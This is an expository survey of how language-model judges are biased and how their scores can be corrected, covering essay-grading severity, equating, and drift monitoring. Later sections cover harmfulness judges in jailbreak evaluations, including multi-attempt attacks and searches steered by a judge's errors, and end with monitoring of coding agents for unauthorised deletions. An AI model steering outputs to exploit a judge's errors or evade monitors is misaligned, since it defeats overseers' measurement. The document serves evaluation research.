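In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one many-facet model to eight human raters and another to 17 small open-weight judges, using the same 1,600 news summaries. Both models passed the usual checks and separated good summaries from bad ones, with reliabilities of 0.86 for the humans and 0.95 for the judges. Yet the two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. At least one group must have been consistently measuring something other than the quality of the summaries, even though its model fit well.

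Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest using judges from several model families when there are no human labels. This dilutes each family's preference for its own answers but leaves any bias the families share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives an example. Judges' ratings of how models behaved tended to match the models' self-descriptions, while human ratings of the same samples did not. Agreement among the judges would have made the self-descriptions look accurate. The judges' ratings of verbosity also correlated more strongly with response length than human ratings did (0.87 compared with 0.44).

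Human raters can also disagree about what quality is. Cong and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.41 between the judges' and the humans' quality estimates when they used only the seven largest judges. It rose to 0.69 when they also dropped the five crowd workers, leaving three expert raters. Random noise probably can't explain the whole increase, because with reliabilities like those above it would lower a correlation by only about a tenth. The crowd workers and the experts therefore seem to have had different standards, and a judge corrected to match one group would still be biased by the other's standards.

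## Essay grading by twelve language models

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit from August 2026, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli measured how severely each judge scored student essays and how much a correction would improve the scores of new work. A many-facet Rasch model estimates the severity but not the improvement. The same corrections apply to any other output that a judge scores on a numerical scale.

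### How the audit worked

Twelve models from four developers scored 977 essays in Portuguese, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 essays in English. Each model scored every essay three times. The Portuguese essays are practice answers for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The exam awards 0 to 200 points, in steps of 40, for each of five skills, for a total out of 1,000. The reference scores for these essays come from websites that mark practice essays. Each essay has one set of marks, with no record of who gave it. The English essays come from four sets in ASAP, a public collection of essays by school students, and two trained raters scored each one independently.

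Sunkavalli pre-registered the main tests, fixing the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. These tests covered the spread in severity, the judges' accuracy compared with a second human rater, the effect of version changes, and whether severity alters the ranking of the judges. The tests of corrections, pass marks, monitoring, and whether severity varies with essay quality were exploratory. Their rules weren't fixed in advance, so a chance result could more easily be mistaken for a real effect.

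### Why correlation cannot reveal severity

The table shows the results for the ENEM essays. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the judge's score and the human score. The last column gives the typical error after subtracting the judge's average difference.

| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human scores | Typical error | Typical error without the average difference |
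|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 | 180 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 | 163 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 165 | 160 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 | 166 | 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 | 161 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | 167 | 155 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | 186 | 156 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | 204 | 160 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | 210 | 159 |
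| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 | 158 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 216 | 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 | 153 |

The average scores of the most lenient and most severe judges were 219 points apart, yet all the correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation but scored essays 147 points too low on average.

Correlation can't reveal uniform leniency or severity because it compares each score with the same rater's average. If a judge takes 150 points off every essay, its average also falls by 150, so every score stays the same distance from the average. For example, if a judge gives 350, 450 and 550 to essays that people scored 500, 600 and 700, its scores have a perfect correlation of 1 with the human scores.

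A judge's severity also does not reliably predict how useful it will be after correction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest typical error, but it would have the smallest if every judge's average difference from the human scores were removed. Even then, the judges would not be very accurate. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human score would produce a typical error of about 180. After correction, Llama 3.3 does no better than that, and Sonnet 4.6 does only 15% better. Noise in the human scores accounts for part of the remaining error. On the four sets of ASAP essays, the best judges' correlations with one human rater ranged from 0.51 to 0.69, while a second human rater's correlations with the first ranged from 0.62 to 0.77.

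Quadratic weighted kappa, another common measure of agreement, does respond to severity. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalises large disagreements most. The judges' kappas on the ENEM essays ranged from 0.18 to 0.38. But a low kappa doesn't show whether a judge is too severe, too lenient or just noisy.

Because severity lowers kappa, removing it could change which judge looks best. Sunkavalli's pre-registered test found no clear evidence of this. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's offsets on half of the essays, removed them from the scores of the other half, and ranked the judges by kappa before and after. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest reversal was 0.029. A reversal had to exceed 0.107 to be distinguishable from those produced by randomly shuffled corrections. The test could therefore have missed a reversal of up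 to about 0.11, more than half the gap between the best and worst judges.

### Comparison with trained human raters

On the ASAP essays, every judge was more severe on average than the two trained raters. The table gives each difference as a percentage of the set's score range.

| ASAP set | Most severe judge | Least severe judge | Spread among 11 judges | Gap between the two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
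| 1 | −42.3% | −9.3% | 33.0% | 0.7% |
| 2 | −26.7% | −4.4% | 22.3% | 0.8% |
| 7 | −38.9% | −23.9% | 15.0% | 0.8% |
| 8 | −24.5% | −1.1% | 23.4% | 1.0% |

The last two columns exaggerate the contrast, because eleven raters tend to span a wider range than two. If severities are normally distributed, the range is about 2.8 times as wide on average. Sunkavalli therefore also compared standard deviations, and the judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times the one implied by the two human raters. But if many people contributed to each of the two sets of human scores, their individual severities would have averaged out, and two single raters might differ more.

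Exam boards also try to keep human raters' scores close together. Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, list standardised rubrics, training and checks during marking among the usual methods. In the real ENEM, two graduates in language or linguistics mark each essay independently, according to Inep's official guide for candidates, *A Redação do Enem* (2025). A third marks it if the first two totals differ by more than 100 points, or if the scores for any one skill differ by more than 80, according to the Brazilian news agency Agência Brasil. The average gap between Llama 3.3 and Sonnet 4.6 is more than twice the 100-point limit for totals.

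The judges were also less accurate than a second human in most of the English sets. In the pre-registered comparison, the best judge's typical error was larger than the typical difference between the two human raters in three of the four sets. In set 7, the judge's error was 3.54 points and the human difference was 1.88. The best judge was slightly closer only in set 8, where its error was 2.63 points and the human difference was 2.74.

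Some language-model judges are as lenient as human graders, or more so. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and Zhai, 2025), GPT-4 and three trained people scored teachers' written comments on classroom videos. GPT-4 was much more lenient than all three. Its log-odds of giving credit were about 1.2 above the human average for comments on the pupils' ideas and about 6.1 above it for comments on the teacher's response, which took more interpretation to score. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of English essays, a language model's overall severity matched that of a human expert.

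An offset measured on one task may be wrong for another, even with the same judge. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones, the judges' severity on the same ENEM essays changed by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, and some judges became more severe while others became more lenient. Rewording the Portuguese rubric barely changed the judges' ranking by severity, but rewording the English one changed it considerably.

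### Mean offset, linear equating and equipercentile mapping

Testing organisations use a family of methods called equating to put scores from different versions of an exam on a common scale. Albano (2016), in *equate Package Vignette*, gives the standard formulas. Here x is the judge's score, and the means and standard deviations (SD) come from an anchor set that both people and the judge have scored:

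mean offset: corrected score = x + (human mean − judge mean)

linear equating: corrected score = human mean + (human SD / judge SD) × (x − judge mean)

Equipercentile mapping replaces the judge's score x with the human score that has the same percentile rank. If x is higher than 84% of the judge's scores, the essay gets the score that is higher than 84% of the human scores. This can correct a bias that grows in one part of the scale and shrinks in another.

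Suppose the judge's scores average 450 with a standard deviation of 100, and the human scores average 600 with a standard deviation of 180. An essay the judge scored 550 gets 700 after the mean offset and 600 + 1.8 × 100 = 780 after linear equating. Equipercentile mapping would also give 780 if both sets of scores were normally distributed.

Sunkavalli compared the methods on the ENEM essays. He or she used 100 randomly chosen anchor essays for each correction and measured the error on 400 others. The table gives the typical error, averaged over the twelve judges and 200 random splits of the essays.

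| Correction | Typical error |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Mean offset | 160 |
| Linear equating | 154 |
| Equipercentile mapping | 178 |

The mean offset achieved most of the possible gain. Its 95% interval (148 to 173) overlaps heavily with that of linear equating (142 to 167), and Sunkavalli does not consider the difference between the two methods established.

Sunkavalli attributes the poor result of equipercentile mapping to overfitting. This is a real risk because the method estimates a separate value for every possible score, which Albano says makes it more sensitive to sampling error than the other two methods. But the more basic cause is probably that it gives the judge's scores the same spread as the human scores. A method that does this has a typical error of about SD × √(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. With a standard deviation of 180 and the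 judges' average correlation of 0.515, the error is about 177 points, even with unlimited anchor essays.

The same formula applies to linear equating as defined above, so its reported error of 154 is surprisingly low. Least-squares regression of human scores on judge scores fits a line with a slope of r × (human SD / judge SD). Its typical error is human SD × √(1 − r²), which is 154 here, so Sunkavalli's "linear equating" was probably a regression. In the example above, with a correlation of 0.5, regression would turn the judge's 550 into 690 instead of 780.

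Regression predicts a single essay's human score better than the equating methods do because it accounts for noise in the judge's scores. A very high score from a judge that correlates only moderately with people is partly luck, so the best prediction of the human score is closer to the average. But this bunches the corrected scores together. With these correlations, their standard deviation would be only about 93 points instead of 180, so almost no essay would get a very high or very low score. The equating methods are therefore better for estimating how many essays would score above 900.

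The audit didn't try circle-arc equating, another method testing organisations can use for small samples. It draws a curve through the lowest possible scores, the highest possible scores and one estimated point in the middle. Livingston and Kim (2010), in *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Equating With Randomly Equivalent Groups*, found it more accurate than mean, linear and equipercentile equating for exams with 50 to 400 test takers per version. They judged each method by how closely its small-sample results matched the equipercentile result for the full group of at least 9,000 people, so they didn't measure how well it predicts individual scores.

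### How many anchor essays are enough

Most of the gain comes from the first 10 anchor essays. The mean offset reduced the typical error from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. These results are close to the theoretical values of 168, 163 and 161. An exact offset would leave a typical error of about 160, and estimating the offset from k essays multiplies the squared error by 1 + 1/k.

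A small anchor set probably made some judges worse, though the averages don't show it. With 10 anchors, the estimated offset has a standard error of about 160/√10 = 51 points. Removing a stable bias helps only if the bias is larger than the standard error of its estimate. Llama 3.3, Llama 4 and Nova 2 Lite all had offsets of 40 points or less, so correcting them with 10 anchors is expected to increase their error. With 100 anchors, the standard error falls to 16 points, and all twelve judges should benefit.

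A larger set of anchors also matters more for estimating the average of a whole year group, because with ten anchors the estimate could easily be 50 points too high or too low.

### What the correction does at a pass mark

Sunkavalli also tested a pass mark of 600 points with Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheap judges. A false fail is an essay that passes on the human score but fails on the judge's, and a false pass is the reverse. Percentages are shares of all essays.

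| Correction | False fails | False passes | Total misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 1% | 57% |
| Mean offset | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Linear equating | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Equipercentile mapping | 14% | 14% | 28% |

The mean offset removed most of the false fails, but it also raised many weak essays above the pass mark. In the audit, differences in the judges' overall severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance in ENEM scores, and their disagreements about particular essays accounted for 14.3%. A constant offset for each judge can remove only the differences in severity.

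Some of the 26% reflects errors in the human scores, but one human score per essay is not enough to tell how much. ASAP set 1 allows a rough comparison with a trained person. The first rater falsely failed 4% of essays, using the second rater's scores as the reference and a pass mark of 4 out of 6. The uncorrected judges falsely failed between 11% and 86%, with a median of 66%. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make pass-or-fail decisions without human help, even after correction.

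### Does severity depend on the quality of the essay?

On the ENEM essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. The judges appear to compress the scale strongly, which Jiao and colleagues call central tendency when human raters do it. If the compression is real, a constant offset can't correct it.

However, errors in the human scores can produce the same pattern even with a perfect judge. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose the human scores average 600 and 70% of their variance reflects real differences in quality. Essays with a human score of 800 then have an average quality of about 600 + 0.7 × 200 = 740, because errors raised many of their scores. A perfect judge gives them 740 on average and appears 60 points too severe. For essays with a human score of 400, it appears 60 points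 too lenient.

*Regressive research*, a paper on psychology experiments, illustrates the problem with a test no better than a coin toss. If people scored essays by tossing coins, the "strong" and "weak" groups would have the same average quality. A perfect judge would therefore give both groups the same average score and would appear to compress the scale completely.

In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) reported that GPT and Llama models compressed scores on two of the ASAP sets and another collection. They grouped essays by a human rater's score and measured each model's difference from that same score. Because the rater's errors affected both the grouping and the difference, regression to the mean could explain some or all of the pattern. They got similar results with the second ASAP rater, but that analysis has the same problem.

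Sunkavalli avoided this by grouping the ASAP essays by the first rater's score and comparing the judges with the second rater. Some essays still enter the top group because the first rater happened to score them too high, but the second rater's errors are independent of the first's. The second rater's average for the group reflects its true quality, so a perfect judge's average would match it.

The results varied between the four sets. In sets 1 and 7, all eleven judges became more severe as quality rose, with median slopes of −0.72 on a 5-point range and −3.28 on a 12-point range. Set 2 showed no such pattern. In set 8, which contains long narratives, the pattern reversed, with a median slope of +2.04 on a 25-point range. Mathew and colleagues used sets 1 and 7, so the compression they reported was at least partly real. The ENEM essays have no second human score, so Sunkavalli treats the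 62 and 216 points as upper limits.

Mathew and colleagues read essays on which models and people disagreed, and they suggest a reason for the compression. The models often gave some credit to short, undeveloped essays that addressed the question, and they took off more marks than people did for small language errors in excellent essays. These patterns may not apply in the same way to long narratives, but the audit didn't test why set 8 differed.

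### What changes when the judge is updated

The audit included five changes from an older model to a newer one. The table shows how the average ENEM score changed in each case. A positive number means the newer model was more lenient.

| Change | Average score | Kappa (90% interval for the change) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
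| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five changes in severity were larger than chance would explain, in a pre-registered test that corrected for the number of comparisons. Sunkavalli had also predicted that the changes would be "silent", meaning that severity would change while kappa stayed practically the same. This prediction failed, because kappa clearly changed in four of the five cases. All the judges ran on one commercial platform, so changes in its software may have contributed to the shifts.

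If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its average score would fall by 133 points even if the pupils wrote equally well. Correcting each version separately with 100 anchor essays removed this false decline to within about 13 points in 95% of simulated cases. The corrected difference is more precise than the offset for a single judge, probably because both versions scored the same anchors, so the human scores and their errors cancel out.

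Some updates to a judge model change more than its average score. Zhang and Yang had old and new versions of three open-weight judges score the same research proposals, and each update caused a different problem. The new Qwen judge was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than the old one. A straight line fitted to 40 or more proposals typically removed over three quarters of this average shift, but even a line fitted to all 220 explained less than 8% of how the shift varied from proposal to proposal.

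The new Gemma judge was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old judge on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. Regression to the mean can't easily explain this reversal, because the proposals were grouped by human reviewers' scores, which weren't used to calculate the difference between the two judges. Every correction Zhang and Yang tried on Gemma's individual scores gave worse results than no correction. One of them, a line fitted to 24 anchor proposals, had a slope of 2.5 and was badly wrong on other proposals. The old judge had scored all the anchors within a two-point range, so they provided little information about the slope.

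The new Mistral judge gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, but no correction can restore distinctions that its scores no longer show. Zhang and Yang therefore recommend checking the new version's scores on an anchor set, which takes about 200 calls. They first check whether more than half the scores have the same value, and if so, they advise against using the judge. They next check whether the ranking of the cases has changed more than it does between two runs of the same version. If it has, they recommend rescoring the old cases or keeping the old judge. They recommend recalibrating only if neither problem appears.

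Under this procedure, the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 warranted recalibration. The two versions' scores fell on opposite sides of a cut-off for 33% of a larger set of proposals, and a correction fitted to the anchors reduced this to 19%. But the anchors understated the change, since GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the anchors and 0.73 stricter on the larger set.

### Monitoring a judge with anchor essays

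Users of a language-model grader can check whether its bias has changed at any time by rescoring old essays, whereas a weather forecaster has to wait for new outcomes. Sunkavalli tested a monitor that uses a paired t-test to compare the scores two versions of a grader give the same anchor essays. With 20 essays, it detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in about 5% of tests.

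The monitor often misses the 19-point change between the Opus versions. Across essays, the difference between two versions' scores had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair, so the average over 20 essays had a standard error of 10 to 23 points. Detecting a 19-point shift reliably took about 100 essays. The monitor doesn't need human labels, but it does need the old version's scores. These should be saved in advance because the old version may become unavailable, as Sonnet 4 did when the platform withdrew it from Sunkavalli's account during the study.

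The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test, and repeating the test makes a false alarm more likely. Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated the common practice of repeating a test at the 5% level every time a new score arrives. The repeated tests raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1. Each time the current judge rescores an anchor case, the monitor bets that the gap between the judge's score and the human label has moved from its original level. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets don't gain on average, and the chance that the stake reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. If it has, the stake tends to grow until it triggers an alarm.

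The anchors also help a team find out why its product's scores have fallen. A worse product can't affect the anchor cases, because their text never changes, so a shift in their scores suggests that the judge has changed. In Li's tests on chatbot answers, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs where the judge was switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. A stricter grading prompt was harder to identify, because it also lowered the product's scores and could trigger the product alarm before the anchors had supplied enough evidence. When the method waited up to 300 further cases for the anchor alarm, it identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. On a second dataset of text summaries, where the stricter prompt lowered scores more, it did so in all 240 runs.

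## Harmfulness judges in safety evaluations

Before they release a model, developers test whether people can get it to produce harmful content. They send it hundreds or thousands of harmful requests, often altered by an attack, a method for getting past the model's refusals. A harmfulness judge then labels each output harmful or harmless. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of requests for which the judge labeled an output harmful.

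In this section, "positive" means harmful. Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it passes. A lenient judge misses harmful outputs, while a severe judge flags harmless ones. The rate of these false alarms is 1 minus specificity.

### What each error does to a reported rate

A lenient judge lowers the measured rate of harmful outputs to a fraction of the true rate, while a severe judge adds false positives to the true rate. The table compares a lenient judge that flags 60% of harmful outputs and no harmless ones with a severe judge that flags every harmful output and 10% of harmless ones.

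| True harm rate | Lenient judge reports | Severe judge reports |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18% | 37% |
| 10% | 6% | 19% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 10.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 10.1% |

The lenient judge's relative error is the same in every row. The severe judge's reported rate can never fall much below 10%, so when harms are rare, that rate depends almost entirely on false alarms.

The two errors also affect comparisons between models differently. If two models have true harm rates of 2% and 4%, the lenient judge reports 1.2% and 2.4%, so the second still looks twice as harmful as the first. The severe judge reports 11.8% and 13.6%, which makes them look almost the same. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) also used a lenient judge, which had a false-alarm rate of at most 1.5% but missed many of the state-aligned answers it was looking for. The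 paper therefore reports its overall rate as "at least 10.91%" and bases its comparisons on odds ratios, which barely change if the judge misses the same share of cases in every group.

A judged rate is hard to correct when the judge is very lenient. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge of customer-transaction agents recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If such a judge raises no false alarms, a judged rate of 10% implies a true rate of 50%. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, the same 10% implies 33%. On one dataset the judge flagged nothing, so no formula can recover the true rate from its verdicts.

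### A validation table that corrects 10% to below zero

*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for models that take spoken requests. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model judged the answers. To check its verdicts, human annotators labelled 500 answers without seeing those verdicts, the tested model's name or whether the defence was on.

| Human label | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe | Total |
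|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 271 | 43 | 314 |
| Unsafe | 3 | 183 | 186 |

The judge's sensitivity is 183/186 = 98.4% and its false-alarm rate is 43/314 = 13.7%, so Youden's J is 0.847. The false alarms make the judge severe. Lin and colleagues conclude that their reported harm rates are upper bounds, which is correct at these error rates if the true rate is below about 89%.

Suppose the same judge flags 10% of another model's answers. The Rogan-Gladen correction, which Lee and colleagues apply to pass-or-fail judges, estimates the share of harmful answers as (0.100 − 0.137) / 0.847 = −4.4%. With a false-alarm rate of 13.7%, the judge should flag at least that share of any large set, so either chance has distorted one of the figures or the false-alarm rate is lower for the new answers.

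Chance could just about explain a judged rate of 10%, because the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 10% to 18%. But some judged rates in the same paper are far lower. On 520 spoken requests from AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests, the judge flagged about three answers from one defended model and none from another. At a false-alarm rate of 13.7%, it would have flagged about 71 answers per model even if all of them were harmless. Its false-alarm rate on those answers must have been below 1%.

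In all 43 false alarms, the model clearly refused and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining the danger or suggesting a legal alternative. The judge probably handles short refusals much better, so its false-alarm rate would depend on how often a model refuses at length, which varies with the model, the request and the defence. Replacing the −4.4% with zero would hide this problem and could make a real harm rate of several percent look like zero.

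The validation table pools five models, with and without the defence, so it can't show whether the judge's error rates differed between them. Such differences can create a false gap, as in Fiedler's comparison of two models on MMLU-Pro. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attacks on two systems truly succeed 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge still reports success rates of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. This happens if its sensitivity and false-alarm rate are 76% and 16% on the first system, but 90% and 30% on the second.

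### How the 500 answers were chosen

Error rates from a validation set can be wrong if researchers choose the cases by the judge's verdict. Lin and colleagues describe a stratified sample, with answers drawn from groups that covered all five models, with and without the defence, and two types of attack on one of the models. They don't mention choosing answers by the verdict.

However, the judge flagged 45% of the sample, compared with an average of about 23% in the paper's main results for the same models, defence settings and attacks. The sample may have drawn more heavily on groups with high harm rates or on other sets of requests, but it may also have included extra flagged answers.

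In the sample, 81.0% of flagged answers and 1.1% of passed answers were harmful. If the researchers had oversampled flagged answers, that would have distorted the false-alarm rate but not these two shares. Reweighting the table so that the judge flags 23% of answers lowers the false-alarm rate from 13.7% to 5.4% and the sensitivity from 98.4% to 95.7%. Correcting a judged rate of 10% would then give 5.1% instead of −4.4%.

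### Why false alarms dominate when harm is rare

Pinterest uses a language model to estimate the share of views that go to content breaking its policies. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) work through a case in which 0.1% of views go to such content. A model with 90% sensitivity misses a tenth of these views, which alone would lower the estimate by 10%. But a false-alarm rate of 0.1% adds about one false alarm for every true violation, so the two errors together make the estimate 90% too high.

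When only 0.1% of outputs are harmful, a small error in the judge's estimated false-alarm rate can exceed the harm rate being measured. A judge that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless outputs could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 1%, ten times the true harm rate. A validation set large enough for common harms can therefore be nearly useless for rare ones.

*AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian tendencies in language models, shows how to report this uncertainty. It corrects its judged rates with the Rogan-Gladen formula and calculates each interval by repeatedly resampling both the test results and the human-labelled cases. Resampling can't account for differences between the judge's error rates on the new outputs and those on the labelled cases.

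### Human labels for flagged outputs only

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is a much larger audit, with 6,642 human labels. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and sent them to four open-weight models, both directly and with four types of attack. A judge called StrongREJECT screened the outputs, and people labelled only the ones it flagged, on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Scores of 3 or more counted as harmful.

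By the paper's counts, 1,437 of the flagged outputs (22%) were harmful and 5,205 (78%) were harmless. The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, but the counts fit its statement that the number of outputs falls as the human score rises.

The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these outputs, half harmful and half harmless for each combination of model and attack. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the judges' average accuracy was only in the mid-50s. It varied with three things:

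- **Attack type.** On outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC of one judge, JailJudge, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.
- **Target model.** On direct requests, the HarmBench judge was 45% accurate for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-27B. Outputs from smaller models were slightly harder to judge overall.
- **Harm category.** Accuracy differed between categories such as cybercrime, harassment and misinformation, and between individual requests. Keeping only the 41 easiest requests raised average accuracy to 70%, though the researchers chose them using the same labels, so the gain may be smaller on new data.

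The judges were close to guessing on these outputs, but they may be more accurate on the full set, because the screening removed nearly all the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and kept the outputs that had already misled one judge. If a model plainly refuses 900 of 1,000 requests, and a judge is right about 99% of the refusals but only 55% of the other outputs, the judge's overall accuracy is about 95%. Some disagreement between the judges and the annotators may also come from how they defined harm, since the annotators counted partial compliance with heavy caveats as harmful and did not ask whether the instructions would work.

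### What correction by precision leaves out

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful. If a judge flags 40% of outputs and its precision is 50%, the corrected rate is 20%. In one comparison, the attack with the highest judged success rate had the lowest rate after correction.

Precision removes false alarms but ignores missed harm. The full harm rate is

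judged rate × precision + (1 − judged rate) × share of passed outputs that are harmful

For the SARSteer sample, the first part is 45.2% × 81.0% = 36.6%. The second part, the three missed answers, adds 0.6 points, which gives the human figure of 37.2%. It is known because people also labelled the answers that the judge passed. Nobody labelled those outputs in the Coin Flip data, so the second part is unknown there.

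Correcting only for false positives can leave out a large share of the harmful outputs, even if few of the outputs the judge passes are harmful, because it passes so many. Suppose the judge flags 5% of outputs with a precision of 22%, so the corrected rate is 1.1%. If 2% of the passed outputs are harmful, they add 1.9 percentage points, and the true rate is 3.0%.

The researchers restricted the labelling because most attempts fail, and labelling thousands of refusals would have used up their budget. Labelling a small random sample of the passed outputs would have been cheaper. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 outputs. People label all 100 and find 60 harmful, then label a random 100 of the 900 passed outputs and find two harmful. Two in 100 implies 18 among the 900, so the estimated harm rate is (60 + 18)/1,000 = 7.8%, with a standard error of about 1.3 points. Correcting only for the judge's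 precision would give 6%.

Pinterest uses a more refined version that samples risky and widely viewed content more often, then weights each item to cancel out its higher chance of selection. Violations were 6 to 11 times as common in the resulting sample as in one drawn by views alone. People check a random subset of the sample, including items that the language model passed.

### Why precision changes with the base rate

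Precision also depends on the base rate, the true share of harmful outputs. When harm is rare, a smaller share of flags are correct, because there are fewer harmful outputs to catch and more harmless ones to flag by mistake. The table applies the SARSteer judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate to four base rates. The last column shows the result of using the validation sample's precision, 81.0%, in every case.

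| True harm rate | Judged rate | Actual precision | Judged rate × 81.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56.0% | 87.8% | 45.4% |
| 37.2% | 45.2% | 81.0% | 36.6% |
| 10% | 22.2% | 44.4% | 17.9% |
| 1% | 14.5% | 6.8% | 11.8% |

A precision measured on a vulnerable model therefore makes a safer model look worse than it is. If a defence cuts the true rate from 37.2% to 1%, the precision-corrected rate falls only from 36.6% to 11.8%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would give the right answer here because the judge's error rates stay the same. Unlike that correction, multiplying by precision can never give a negative rate, so the result gives no sign that the precision is wrong.

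### Selecting outputs by the judge's score

Many attacks try the same request repeatedly, and an evaluation often counts the request as a success if the judge flags any of the outputs as harmful. Over many attempts, even a low false-alarm rate makes at least one false alarm likely. If the rate is f, the chance of at least one false alarm among n independent harmless outputs is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Attempts per request | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% |
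|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

One attack in the Coin Flip audit made up to 10,000 attempts per request. False alarms on the same request tend to come from the same feature of the outputs, so the real chances of at least one false alarm are probably lower than in the table. They still rise with the number of attempts, even with the same judge and the same error rate per output.

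Correcting an attack's success rate with judge error rates measured on ordinary outputs fails when the attack makes many attempts and counts as successful if any one is flagged. Suppose a model never produces harm, the judge has a 1% false-alarm rate, and the attack makes 100 attempts. The judge flags at least one attempt 63.4% of the time, so the measured success rate is 63.4%. Correcting with the 1% rate and perfect sensitivity gives (0.634 − 0.01) / 0.99 = 63.0%, so nearly the whole error remains.

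The same thing happens with numerical scores, which contain a bias b and a random error. The highest-scoring of many outputs probably has a large positive random error. If 100 outputs are equally harmful and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score is still 2.5 points too high on average after b is subtracted. With 1,000 outputs, it is 3.2 points too high.

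Selection also makes attacks hard to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack had 392 attempts per request, compared with one for the older attack. Even with a perfect judge, an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated unaltered requests 50 times to an older Llama model, the judged success rate reached 83%. In another study of that model, the best attack had reached 88% under a slightly different judge.

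Other attacks use the judge's score to guide a search, which can lead them toward outputs that the judge wrongly flags as harmful. In the Coin Flip data, human ratings of harm didn't clearly rise as the attacks progressed. This is consistent with the attacks exploiting the judge's errors, but the judge's scores didn't rise consistently either. The screening had also removed most early refusals, so any shift from refusal to compliance would be hard to see.

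*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request. If the judge's precision is 22% and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one output is harmful rises from 22% with one flagged output to about 71% with five. But if the judge flags all five because of the same harmless feature, the extra outputs raise that chance only slightly.

Using a second judge for the final verdict may not help much either. Chouldechova and colleagues found that choosing outputs with a separate scoring model, instead of the final judge itself, reduced the judged success rate only modestly. The two models had the same kind of training, so they may have shared many errors. It is safer to have people label a random sample of the selected outputs, with the number of attempts unchanged. The resulting precision applies to that attack and number of attempts.

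### Scoring how serious a failure is

Some judges rate how serious a failure is instead of only flagging it. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compared 16 models that scored 2,904 coding sessions from 1 to 10. The researchers had inserted failures such as exposed passwords or unauthorised deletions into real sessions.

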